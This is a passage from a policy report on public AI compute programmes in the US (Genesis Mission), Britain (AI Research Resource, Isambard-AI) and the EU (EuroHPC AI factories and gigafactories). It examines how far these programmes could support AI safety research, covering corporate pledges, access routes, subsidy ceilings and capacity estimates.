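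The projects the department has described closely follow the topics. Nine of October's 12 large projects deal with fusion, RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare-earth extraction, enzymes, rugged microchips, accelerators and quantum error correction. The publicised project closest to safety work is Spotter-AI, software from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) for detecting cyberattacks and protecting scientific data, which appears in Компьютерное Обозрение's *HPE розгортає нові AI-системи проєктах ініціативи Genesis Mission Міненерго США*. It guards against outside attackers, not the model's own behaviour. Some of the small projects could include relevant work under a scientific title, but funding such work was plainly not a goal of Genesis.

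Even with a suitable topic, a safety nonprofit applying as part of a large team would have needed an industry partner (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The think tank IFP describes Phase II as a partnership of national laboratories, companies and nonprofits or universities, any of which can lead. Requiring a company partner is an awkward fit for a lab that gave up customers to escape commercial pressure, though a research partner would presumably exert less pressure than customers and investors.

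### Frontier labs as donors

In Genesis, the government and technology companies mainly provide money and computing to scientists. The frontier labs are among the providers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the organisations that signed agreements with the department in December 2025. A Genesis Mission Consortium now coordinates such partnerships.

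Partners made the first large set of pledges in July 2026, committing more than $800 million in computing, access to models, expertise and some direct funding (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Google pledged $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units of text by which labs charge for using their models. Microsoft offered $60 million, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). Researchers can spend $40 million of it on Microsoft's cloud over three years, and the remaining $20 million is for engineering help.

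Then on 8 October 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in tools and compute credits. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* gives the amounts:

| Company | Pledge, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic, Google | $150 million each |
| AMP, Emerald AI | $100 million each |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $50 million each |

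The companies pledged compute credits, not cash. The White House did not state when the companies would deliver the credits, how agencies would divide them or how their value was calculated, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. If the companies used list prices, the credits cost them less than the headline figures. Even at face value, OpenAI's pledge equals about a day and a half of its 2026 compute budget, and Anthropic's equals four or five days of its research compute.

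Adding the July and October totals would probably count some pledges twice. The sum is about $3.2 billion, but in November Gil put partner contributions at $2.5 billion, and Google made pledges on both occasions. The October list does not include Microsoft or IBM, which has offered up to $50 million of access to its quantum computers. If that list repeated most of the other July pledges, adding Microsoft's and IBM's would bring its total to $2.51 billion, almost exactly Gil's figure. The match may be a coincidence, since Gil was giving round numbers to a conference audience and could have counted differently.

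National Compute, a new company that pools computing capacity from many suppliers, also planned to donate $100 million in compute credits. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari* attributes this to Politico, which cited two anonymous sources. The company has lined up 750 MW of capacity and wants 2 GW by 2030. It isn't on the October list under that name, so its credits may be additional or may be listed under a backer's name. Co-founder Anjney Midha said there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. He hopes cheaper access to computing will bring more labs into the market, which is nearly the opposite of replacing commercial revenue.

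In return for their contributions, consortium members get access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure. The data is likely the most attractive of these to a frontier lab. OpenAI already has more computing than the department could lend it, but it can't buy decades of measurements from particle accelerators and nuclear facilities. IFP thinks the partnerships will benefit public science if federally funded researchers learn from the companies and use their resources. It warns against simply handing the companies public money, data or knowledge.

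The companies may also gain customers. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, told Host that in Genesis a company first makes an investment "and then the revenue will flow". A scientist who spends two years building experiments around one lab's model has a good reason to keep paying for it when the free credits run out. AI Now and Data & Society made a similar prediction about NAIRR in 2021. If they are right, Genesis strengthens the link between frontier AI and commercial revenue by giving labs another place to sell. Genesis also relies on that revenue, because a lab that stopped serving customers would have much less to donate and would need to ask for support itself.

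### Machines shared with suppliers

The computers that the department builds with companies are closer to public support for a company's own computing. The department lists Lux as a partnership with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice as partnerships with Nvidia and Oracle's cloud business. HPE is building Lux with AMD and Oak Ridge. The department describes all three as "novel public-private partnerships" that increase the computing available at its centres. Its timeline lists no partner for Frontier or Aurora.

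The department's timeline does not show who will pay for the chips or how the department and its partners will divide the hours. On Frontier and Aurora, INCITE, ALCC and the directors' pool account for all the time that outside users and the centres can allocate. Who pays matters because a company that buys the chips for a shared machine will presumably want some of the hours, and those hours might never enter a public competition.

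How the hours are divided would matter a great deal on a machine the size of Solstice. At the rental price used above, a year of its time is worth about $4.8 billion, so each tenth of the hours is worth $480 million, about the same as two weeks of Anthropic's research compute. Scientists would still have more AI computing than any existing public machine gives them if the partners kept half the hours. If the partners kept nine-tenths, the department would mainly be providing a site and power for their data centre.

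Federal scientists already plan to use some of the public hours on Equinox to train models for cleaning up nuclear waste, according to IFP. None of the named partners is a frontier lab. But if Oracle could sell its hours to anyone, a frontier lab might rent part of a machine in a national laboratory to serve its own customers.

The same kind of contract could support a lab with no customers. The government would provide the building, electricity and operating staff, and a donor or the Treasury would buy the chips. The lab would get a fixed share of the machine's hours for several years, and in exchange it would publish its safety results and not sell its models. This arrangement would avoid INCITE's yearly competition and its preference for single studies. As far as its announcements show, the department has not offered such terms to anyone, but Lux and Equinox suggest that it is willing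 to design a machine around an outside partner.

### Where the federal money comes from

Whether Genesis adds to public research or takes from it is disputed. IFP finds that most of the program's money comes from the department's regular budget, including funds for projects its Office of Science was already supporting, and from money the national laboratories set aside for their own research. The One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending law, added $150 million for civilian AI in science and $115 million for the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Even if all $265 million had gone to the platform and the first call for proposals, it would have covered less than half of their combined $613 million.

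*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil and IFP could both be right about part of the spending, because an accelerator project that the Office of Science funded in 2025 can join Genesis without taking money from any other project. New grants are harder to explain this way. When the budget is fixed, funding an AI project in fusion leaves less money for fusion research without AI. Lockwood thinks the order's list of priorities implicitly demotes basic science.

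In July 2026 the White House also announced more than $5 billion in commitments from 20 federal agencies. The Department of Defense expects to contribute over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and more than $1.3 billion the next. It is unclear how much of the $5 billion is new money. The examples officials gave, such as quantum computing, biomanufacturing and space propulsion, do not include making frontier models safe.

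For 2027, Trump asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Department of Energy office, the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, to support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. The House signalled that it would leave the money out, and the Senate was still considering it when IFP published its analysis. IFP wants Congress to fund Genesis once the department has clearer goals, but it doubts that the department can compete with industry on computing and suggests that the department might do better as a coordinator. The full $1.2 billion, which includes money for quantum research, is about a tenth of what Anthropic appears to spend on research compute in a year.

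## Britain's Isambard-AI and the AI Research Resource

Britain's public AI computing began alongside its work on AI safety. In November 2023 the government hosted an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI and launched the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models. That same week UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funding agency, announced £300 million for the first phase of the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The money went to Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge that Zenith has since replaced.

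According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, the government confirmed funding for Isambard-AI in late 2023, and ordinary users got onto the full system in August 2025. Machines of this size usually take three to five years, but the builders saved time by using prefabricated modules. Even so, Isambard-AI took about 21 months, and at the recent pace of growth the largest private site would become about eight times bigger in that time.

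### The AI Security Institute's share

The government promised the institute priority access to the new machines, but does not appear to have published what share of them the institute would get or how many hours it has used. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI but does not decide who gets time. BriCS's *Applying for Access* directs users to the government's calls for projects, a fund for startups, or a small allocation for University of Bristol academics. The institute is not on that list, but as part of the government it could presumably get hours without answering a public call, so it may have used some.

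The government can still honour its promise because, in the terms for the two routes with the largest awards, UKRI and the science ministry reserve the right to pause other users' access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". If someone published the weights of a dangerous new model, for instance, ministers could clear part of Isambard-AI so that the institute could examine the model. Priority would not help the institute test closed models, because it needs the developers' permission to do that.

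The government has also given substantial funding to the institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The autumn 2026 Budget added another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by techUK, the trade association for British technology companies. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $156 million, nearly enough to rent a machine like Isambard-AI for a year at the lower of the two prices used above, though the institute can also spend the money on salaries.

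The same Budget included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. As with NAIRR and Genesis, the frontier labs are donors to public safety work.

### The four access routes

Everyone else has to apply, and UKRI has offered four routes for outside researchers and companies. These provide only computing time, and the calls state that no funding is available.

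| Route | Who can apply | GPU hours | Period | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | up to 10,000 | 3 months | open |
| Rapid Access | UK-registered small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) | up to 20,000 | 3 months | open |
| Innovator | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | closed in January 2026 |
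| AI Open Access | UK researchers and AI developers in any sector | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | closed in July 2026 |

The government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, requires every project to take place in Britain and aim to benefit the country. LawZero therefore could not apply from Montreal, but it could if it opened a British office. The guidance also allows only research organisations to do fundamental research, which has no immediate application planned. A company can do feasibility studies, industrial research (seeking knowledge for new products) or experimental development (turning that knowledge into prototypes).

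#### Gateway

UKRI designed Gateway for people who are new to AI supercomputers or want to test their software before they ask for more time. An award of 10,000 hours would be enough to run one of Isambard-AI's four-chip nodes continuously for the full three months, with some hours left over. A team that has used more than 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%.

Safety research fits this route fairly well. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* gives examples of suitable topics, including algorithms that withstand adversarial attacks, explain their decisions clearly, or detect bias. A group could use the hours to look for signs of deception inside a small published model. The group would also have to explain how the project supports the government's industrial strategy, its "missions" or another policy priority. UKRI's lists of missions and sectors do not include AI safety,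 but an applicant could reasonably point to the AI Security Institute as evidence that the government cares about it.

A member of staff gives each application a light review, and successful teams should get access about a month after they apply, much faster than with INCITE. A researcher can submit any number of applications, provided each stands alone. A safety lab with ten researchers could therefore run several small studies at once, but it could not split one large study into ten pieces. UKRI also favours people who have never used the resource, so a lab's chances would fall if it kept coming back.

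#### Rapid Access

Rapid Access offers twice as many hours, but only to SMEs, and only for developing AI products before they go on sale. UKRI (2025) lists feasibility studies, industrial research and experimental development as eligible, and leaves out fundamental research.

A startup that planned to sell software for detecting misbehaviour by AI agents could use this route to build it. A nonprofit that wanted to study the same misbehaviour and publish the results would be much better off with Gateway. Organisations that intend to earn revenue can therefore get 20,000 hours, compared with 10,000 for those that don't.

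#### Innovator

The Innovator route was the next step up. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* set aside 2 million GPU hours for it, enough for 13 to 40 projects. UKRI expected applicants to have used Gateway or Rapid Access. Teams that had used neither were on probation for the first month and received the full award only after showing that their software worked at scale, for example by using 10,000 hours.

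Applicants also had to review one another's proposals, a method known as distributed peer review. Each reviewed about five, and UKRI rejected the application of anyone who missed the review deadline. It split applicants into separate pools so that nobody could improve their own chances by marking a competitor down.

UKRI then sorted the proposals into three tiers. Proposals in the top tier got hours first, by lottery if there were not enough for all of them. Any remaining hours could go to the middle tier, again partly by lottery, and the bottom tier got none. Only proposals that had passed a quality threshold entered the lottery.

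A lottery of this kind may help unusual safety projects, because a proposal that reviewers agree is good no longer has to be more popular than one on drug discovery. But a lab that had given up its customers could not rely on a lottery to sustain its research programme, since it would have to pay its engineers whether or not it won.

The permitted topics were new algorithms, AI-assisted research, work with data and early product development. These were broad enough to include safety, but none mentioned it, and UKRI described the route as support for projects that would "expand AI capabilities and push current AI boundaries". A proposal to find faults in existing models could have met the criteria, but the designers clearly did not have such work in mind.

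#### AI Open Access

AI Open Access took over the topics of the Innovator route and raised the maximum award to 1.4 million hours, about 3% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. A team that spread the maximum award over a year would have the equivalent of 160 chips running full-time. AI Open Access is the only one of the four routes that awards enough time to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V2.

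It is also the hardest to use for safety research. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* ties awards to the government's AI for Science strategy, with six priority areas: materials science, fusion energy, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. Reviewers consider how well a proposal fits these areas as part of their first scoring criterion. The last area includes "development of novel algorithms and software tools", so a safety team could try to qualify by presenting its work as a way to make AI scientists more reliable. A safety applicant to Genesis would need to do the same.

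The calls for Gateway, Innovator and AI Open Access have no rule like the NAIRR Pilot's publication rule, but winners must also accept terms that come with the offer letter. If those terms don't include one either, Britain's programme would suit a team that deliberately trains deceptive models and does not want to release them.

Applications for AI Open Access closed on 17 July 2026, according to govdiff's *AI Research Resource* (2026), a log of changes to a government web page. govdiff also recorded a new call for cloud access that day. By November, the government's main page for the programme, also titled *AI Research Resource*, linked to UKRI guidance only for Gateway and Rapid Access. A university safety group that finishes a successful Gateway project therefore has no larger UKRI route to move on to until the next call opens.

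### What companies have to spend

A minister told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the resource was free for scientists, public bodies, startups and SMEs (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). However, companies still have to fund part of their projects, because free computing time counts as a subsidy under the Subsidy Control Act 2022 and UKRI limits how much of a project's cost the subsidy can cover. Universities are exempt from this limit, but other organisations are not, and those probably include many safety nonprofits unless UKRI recognises them as research organisations.

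The ceilings for Gateway depend on the size of the organisation and how close the work is to a product. If the free compute may make up at most a share *r* of a project's total eligible costs, then

own spending ≥ value of the compute × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

| Organisation | Ceiling for feasibility studies and industrial research | Own spending per £1 of compute | Ceiling for experimental development | Own spending per £1 of compute |
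|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | 70% | £0.43 | 45% | £1.22 |
| Medium | 60% | £0.67 | 35% | £1.86 |
| Large | 50% | £1.00 | 25% | £3.00 |

UKRI's Gateway call does not give the price per GPU hour used to value an award. At the rental prices used earlier, 10,000 hours are worth $34,000 to $60,000. A small safety company doing industrial research would need to spend at least $15,000 to $26,000 of its own, and three months of one engineer's pay would probably cover that. A large company building a prototype would need to spend $102,000 to $180,000.

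The rule has more effect on large awards. If the same ceilings apply to AI Open Access, a small company that wanted all 1.4 million hours for industrial research would have to find $2.0–3.6 million, the cost of ten to eighteen engineers for a year at $200,000 each. The government sensibly does not want companies to take hours they have no staff to use, or to gain an unfair advantage over competitors. But the rule means that a company or nonprofit without revenue has to raise cash before it can accept a large amount of free compute.

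Rapid Access applicants must also declare their project costs and subsidy history, according to UKRI. A frontier lab the size of Anthropic could not use that route. Gateway's ceilings allow for large organisations, so a big lab with researchers in London might qualify, but it would gain almost nothing from so small an award.

### Compute for startups

The government's largest commitment to AI companies is Sovereign AI, which is separate from these routes. This £500 million public body buys shares in British startups, like a venture capital fund, and gives some of them supercomputer time. But its first call for projects, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), was for universities and public research organisations. They had a week to propose short projects in fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, or defence and national security.

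Startups gained access the following spring. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* announced a first investment in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, and supercomputer access for six others. Each startup could receive up to 1 million fully funded GPU hours. Underside's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a blog post about the announcement, puts the total for the six at more than 3 million.

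Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, which account for the 67 million GPU hours that TechRadar mentioned. Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million GPU hours a year running nonstop. Meeting the startups' requests would therefore take the entire machine about seventeen months, leaving nothing for universities or the AI Security Institute during that time.

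This comparison probably exaggerates the shortage. Companies tend to ask for more of something when it is free, and some of the 200 may have lacked the engineers to use what they requested. The average request was about 335,000 hours, a third of the maximum. Still, if the companies needed only a quarter of the hours they requested, those hours would take up more than a third of Isambard-AI for a year. The fund responded by doubling the compute it offers to startups, but that round has since closed.

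Some applicants wanted to build frontier models. The scheme comes closer to public support for a frontier lab than any of UKRI's routes, though 1 million hours would provide only about 7% of GPT-4's training compute. But it is meant to help companies grow commercially, not to replace their revenue. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* lists a "scaling pathway" as one of the fund's four criteria for judging applicants, and the government hopes to create companies that compete globally. A lab that promised never to sell anything would therefore struggle to show how it would grow.

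Safety work falls under "trust & assurance", one of the scheme's focus areas. A startup that tests other companies' models for a fee would fit. The fund also runs a £100 million procurement scheme in which government bodies pay companies to solve particular problems. One of its first four challenges is to find reliable ways of managing the risks of AI agents, such as better monitoring and controls. Suppliers keep their intellectual property, and the government encourages them to sell what they develop.

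A government contract for safety tools may be worth more to a small safety company than computing time, because the money can pay salaries. The company would still have to please a customer, but a government that buys safety tools presumably wants them to work. That is a healthier pressure than the need to release a more capable model before a rival does.

### Who has used the resource, and with what results

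Isambard-AI had served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users by its first anniversary, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs BriCS, said use had exceeded even the centre's expectations because demand had been "pent up".

The government commissioned a more systematic assessment from the consultants London Economics. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises the evaluation, which covers the setup and first period of operation of Isambard-AI and Dawn. It counts 414 projects at 43 universities, which were the heaviest users. About two-fifths of all users said the resource had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority of those surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access.

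These answers are encouraging, but one would expect them from people who have just received something valuable for free. They also do not show what users would have done without the free computer time. Some might have rented chips or run the same study at a smaller scale.

London Economics found that the machines had enough capacity to meet demand in the period it examined, but that demand had begun to approach that capacity as new allocations started, especially those for Sovereign AI. Universities and safety researchers will therefore face more competition for hours than the early users did, much of it from companies.

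In a companion report, London Economics put its central estimate of the return on Britain's public spending on AI compute at £6 for every £1. The estimate covers AI compute in general, not Isambard-AI alone. It may help ministers argue for more machines. But a programme that has to justify itself by its economic return has good reason to favour applicants who will bring a product to market over safety researchers, because much of the value of safety research comes from preventing accidents.

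Safety was one of the original aims. When the government hired London Economics in February 2025, for about £265,000, it asked whether the resource had led to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider adoption of AI "and safer AI", according to Contracts Finder (2025), the official register of public contracts. The findings Salmon reports are about innovation, skills and partnerships between universities and industry, and none concerns safety. The University of Bristol mentions research into how easily someone can corrupt an AI agent, so some safety work has taken place, but the evaluation's headline results don't show how much.

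Another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated for the government that British users currently need 33–40 billion H100 hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even 33 billion hours a year would require 3.8 million H100s running continuously, nearly a fifth of all the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. This seems too high for Britain, unless it includes a lot of computing that British users want but do not have.

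Technopolis also reports that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced compute. If this were a share of the hours demanded, it would be at least 5 billion hours a year, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. The percentage therefore probably describes how survey respondents get their computing, and Technopolis warns that existing users of national machines are probably over-represented in the survey. For academics the share was just under a third, which better indicates how much a university safety group might depend on public compute.

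### The twentyfold pledge

In January 2025 the UK government promised to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. The *UK Compute Roadmap*, published that July, set aside over £1 billion for the expansion, as part of a plan to spend up to £2 billion on public computing. The plan also included up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

So far it has delivered a small part of this. Isambard-AI became fully operational in the month the Roadmap was published, but the government had paid for it under earlier plans. The main addition since then is Zenith, which UKRI added to its Gateway call in October 2026 when it removed Dawn, a machine with 1,024 Intel chips. UKRI still describes Isambard-AI as the country's most powerful public computer. If that is also true for AI work, Zenith is less powerful than Isambard-AI, and the resource probably has less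 than twice the capacity it had in mid-2025.

The Edinburgh machine is further off. EPCC, the university centre that will run it, was still choosing a supplier in the autumn and expects to begin service in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC, 2026). According to Salmon, the Labour government and its predecessor long argued over whether anyone had allocated the money for the project.

If the government keeps its promise in full, with Isambard-AI as the baseline, the AI Research Resource would have the capacity of about 109,000 of that machine's chips, roughly what OpenAI was using at the end of 2023. Even if one lab received all of it, that capacity would cover less than half of what Anthropic already appears to spend on research compute, at the rental prices used above.

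Twentyfold growth over five years is about 1.8 times a year, which only matches the worldwide trend for public computing. Private computing, which is growing faster, would be 143 times larger after five years. If both trends held, the British resource in 2030 would be a seventh of its starting size relative to private computing, even if the government kept its promises.

More chips would still help safety researchers who do not need to match the frontier. With twenty times the capacity, Gateway awards could grow from 10,000 hours to 200,000 with no fewer winners, enough for experiments on much larger models. That depends on who gets the new hours, which startups already compete for at present capacity, and on whether Britain can power and connect the machines. In November 2026 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the country's computing infrastructure,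 amid concerns about electricity costs, grid connections and the supply of advanced processing capacity, according to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026).

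## The EuroHPC AI factories and Europe's larger projects

An AI factory is a public supercomputer equipped for AI, along with the engineers, data and training that outside users need to work on it. GAIA, a factory in Kraków, plans to specialise in healthcare, space technology and language models. Its host, the computing centre Cyfronet, has curated satellite images for years, so a startup monitoring crops from space could begin training a model without first collecting its own images. The example comes from *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), a study of Poland's AI factories by the think tank Interface.

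The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) has allocated supercomputer time to industrial as well as scientific users since 2021, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. In June 2024 the EU amended the law governing EuroHPC JU with Regulation 2024/1732, which let it buy, upgrade and run AI factories. By June 2025 EuroHPC JU had three access modes for AI companies and a separate one for scientists.

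The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking has selected 19 AI factories in 16 countries, plus 13 smaller linked centres called antennas. It does not appear to have published how many factories were fully running at the end of 2026. In March it expected them to open gradually during the year and planned 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade. Neither of Poland's two factories was operating when Interface published its study in July. Companies do not have to wait for the new machines, because the access calls also cover existing ones such as LUMI in Finland.

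### Three ways in for companies

The modes for companies differ mainly in how much time they offer and how carefully EuroHPC JU examines each application.

| Mode | Intended users | GPU hours | Period | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | beginners, startups and other SMEs | a small allocation | 1–3 months | first come, first served; access within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | startups and other SMEs that know supercomputers | up to 50,000 | 1–3 months | first come, first served; approval within 4 working days |
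| Large Scale | developers of large AI models and applications | more than 50,000 | up to 1 year | expert panel; two application rounds a month |

In *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), EuroHPC JU says it checks applicants' eligibility and technical needs but does not make them compete. Its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises access almost as quickly as Playground, with a much larger award. Applicants to INCITE, by contrast, wait about five months for a decision. The Fast Lane maximum is enough to run about 23 chips continuously for three months, and is two and a half times what a British SME can get through Rapid Access. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* directs companies that need more to Large Scale.

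A safety startup could benefit from this system. To train a few dozen small models for a controlled experiment, it could apply for Fast Lane on a Monday and have approval by Friday. It would not have to convince reviewers from another field, such as materials science, that deception in language models is important.

According to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, time is free for startups and other SMEs that use it for innovation, while other industrial users can pay for what they use. Anthropic would therefore be a paying customer. A small nonprofit's position is less clear. Under the EU's standard definition, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, and it must carry on some economic activity, whatever its legal form. A nonprofit that sold safety tests to AI companies could qualify, but one that had given up customers might not count as an enterprise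 and would then have to apply as a research organisation. LawZero, which aimed to grow to more than 200 people, could also exceed the staff limit.

EuroHPC JU also limits the total time companies can have. In June 2025 the limit was 30% of EuroHPC's share of access time, according to the EuroHPC JU presentation *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). The host country gets hours in proportion to what it paid, and it splits the cost of a factory equally with EuroHPC JU, so companies could get up to about 15% of the factory's total time through these modes.

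On a factory with 25,000 chips, that would be 3,750 chips, or about 33 million GPU hours a year, enough for about 650 full Fast Lane awards. A single company that won all of it could do about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a year if the chips were as fast as Isambard-AI's. That is more than twice the compute used for GPT-4, but less than a tenth of what xAI used for Grok 4. The limit applies to EuroHPC's time as a whole, so the share on any one machine could be higher.

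Companies that win certain challenges run by the European Innovation Council, an EU funding body for startups, skip the evaluation and get priority. The EU chooses them partly for their commercial promise. As with Britain's Sovereign AI scheme, a plan to sell something helps a company get free compute.

#### The national half

A host country has to decide separately how to give away its half of a factory's computing time. Marek Kasztelnik, who coordinates GAIA, told Interface that selective free access for companies can count as state aid that distorts competition. An EU act exempts EuroHPC's half from this problem, so startups can already use it for free. Poland had not yet set up a mechanism for its half, and Kasztelnik thought each host country would have to find its own solution.

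The exemption makes a large award easier to accept than in Britain, where companies must pay part of a project's costs. A European startup using EuroHPC's half of an AI factory can get computing hours for free, though it still needs money for its engineers.

#### Location, permitted use and reporting

Applicants must live in, or have an establishment in, an EU member state or a country associated with one of the EU's main research or digital programmes. The countries eligible for EuroHPC's older machines include Britain, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine. LawZero's planned office in Berlin would meet the location requirement.

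EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* has no rule limiting the machines to civilian work, and Interface's prospective users include a defence startup. Users agree to acknowledge the machine in their publications, contribute to events that publicise its work and submit a report when their time ends. These general duties are much lighter than NAIRR's publication rule, and a team could probably meet them without releasing a dangerous model, though each call can add conditions. Cyfronet takes no share of the intellectual property that users create on its machines.

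### Whether safety research fits the scientists' track

Scientists apply through AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects, a mode open to universities, research institutes, public authorities, and companies taking part in EU-funded research. In June 2025 this mode could use up to 25% of EuroHPC's share, compared with 20% for EuroHPC's earlier AI route.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) focuses on "ethical Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and cutting-edge foundation Models", including large language models, but does not name safety research. It describes the access mode as intended for research that relies on AI models as part of its workflow. Research on why a language model deceives its users clearly relies on a model, even though the description seems written for a biologist who uses AI to predict protein shapes. A safety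 group could therefore apply without disguising its work as something else, which it might have to do under Genesis or AI Open Access.

Peer reviewers judge applications on excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan. There is a deadline roughly every two months, and successful applicants get access within a month of it, for six months. A team could therefore begin its experiments while the frontier model it wanted to understand was still in use.

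Projects with EU research funding pass without further evaluation and get priority. A safety group that already has an EU grant would therefore have both money for salaries and a strong claim to computing time. A group without a grant has to compete for what is left. A six-month award is too short for a lab to plan a research programme around, unless it can rely on winning one after another.

Playground now provides the small awards that Bas and Acelas recommended, but only to companies. None of the four access modes for AI provides the pool of compute they proposed for the EU's AI Office.

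### Two competitions for large models

The EU has also tried to concentrate computing on a few developers. Its Large AI Grand Challenge reportedly offered each of up to four winners 2 million GPU hours and €250,000, which would have paid one engineer for a little over a year. At the H100 rental prices used earlier, the computing would be worth $6.8–11.9 million, or roughly 25 to 40 times the cash. Most EuroHPC chips were older or weaker than H100s at the time, so the real ratio was lower, but computing must still have been by far the larger part of the prize.

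The Frontier AI Grand Challenge followed in February 2026. Its single winner would get up to 2.5% of all EuroHPC computing capacity for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). Applicants had two months to propose a general-purpose model with at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. They had to show experience in developing large models and commit to open science and the EU's AI Act, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. A newly founded safety lab would have struggled to meet the experience requirement.

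In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

Nobody has published the award in GPU hours. As a generous guess, suppose that EuroHPC's capacity equals 50,000 chips like Isambard-AI's. The winner would then have 1,250 chips, or 11 million GPU hours over the year. At 40% utilisation this would provide

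11 million × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about three-quarters of GPT-4's training compute and 3% of Grok 4's. At the same rental prices the time would be worth $37–65 million, which Anthropic appears to spend on research compute in one or two days. EuroHPC's capacity is growing as new factories open, so the award could prove larger than this, but it would have to be many times larger to match the 2025 frontier.

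The winner can still build a model with 400 billion parameters. EuroHPC JU encouraged applicants to use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters to process each token of text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. With 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a model with all 400 billion parameters active could therefore train on about 6.5 trillion tokens, and one with a tenth of them active could train on about 65 trillion. Parameter count is thus a poor guide to the amount of computing used to train a model. EUROPA's model could reach 400 billion parameters, a scale the Commission associates with the most advanced systems, without being one of them.

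This competition comes closer than any of the ordinary access modes to the support a frontier lab needs, but EuroHPC JU's announcement offers computing time and mentions no cash prize. Unless the consortium gets money separately, its members will have to pay their engineers from sales, investment or other grants.

If EUROPA's model is good, safety researchers could benefit more from it than from many small awards of supercomputer time. They could run it themselves and examine its internals, and an open developer might also share its data and intermediate versions. But the commitment to openness would rule out a lab that wanted to train a dangerous model and keep the weights secret.

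### The gigafactories

The EU plans to reach the frontier by having companies build much larger sites, called AI gigafactories, and buying computing time on them. The law behind the plan, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), has been in force since January 2026. The Council wrote that even the most advanced AI factories would develop "mainly middle-range AI models", and that the next generation of frontier models would need at least three to four times as many chips as the largest factory has.

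Earlier plans called for more than 100,000 chips in every gigafactory. The tender that opened in July 2026 covers up to seven sites of two sizes, and only the three larger sites have to reach that number, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum chips at first | 25,000 | 40,000 |
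| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site at first | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| Further EU money for expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The initial chip minimums, in H100-equivalents, come from EuroHPC JU's preliminary briefing for bidders, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). The amounts of money come from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). The technology journalist Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the new sites would together more than double the EU's AI compute.

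#### Money and timetable

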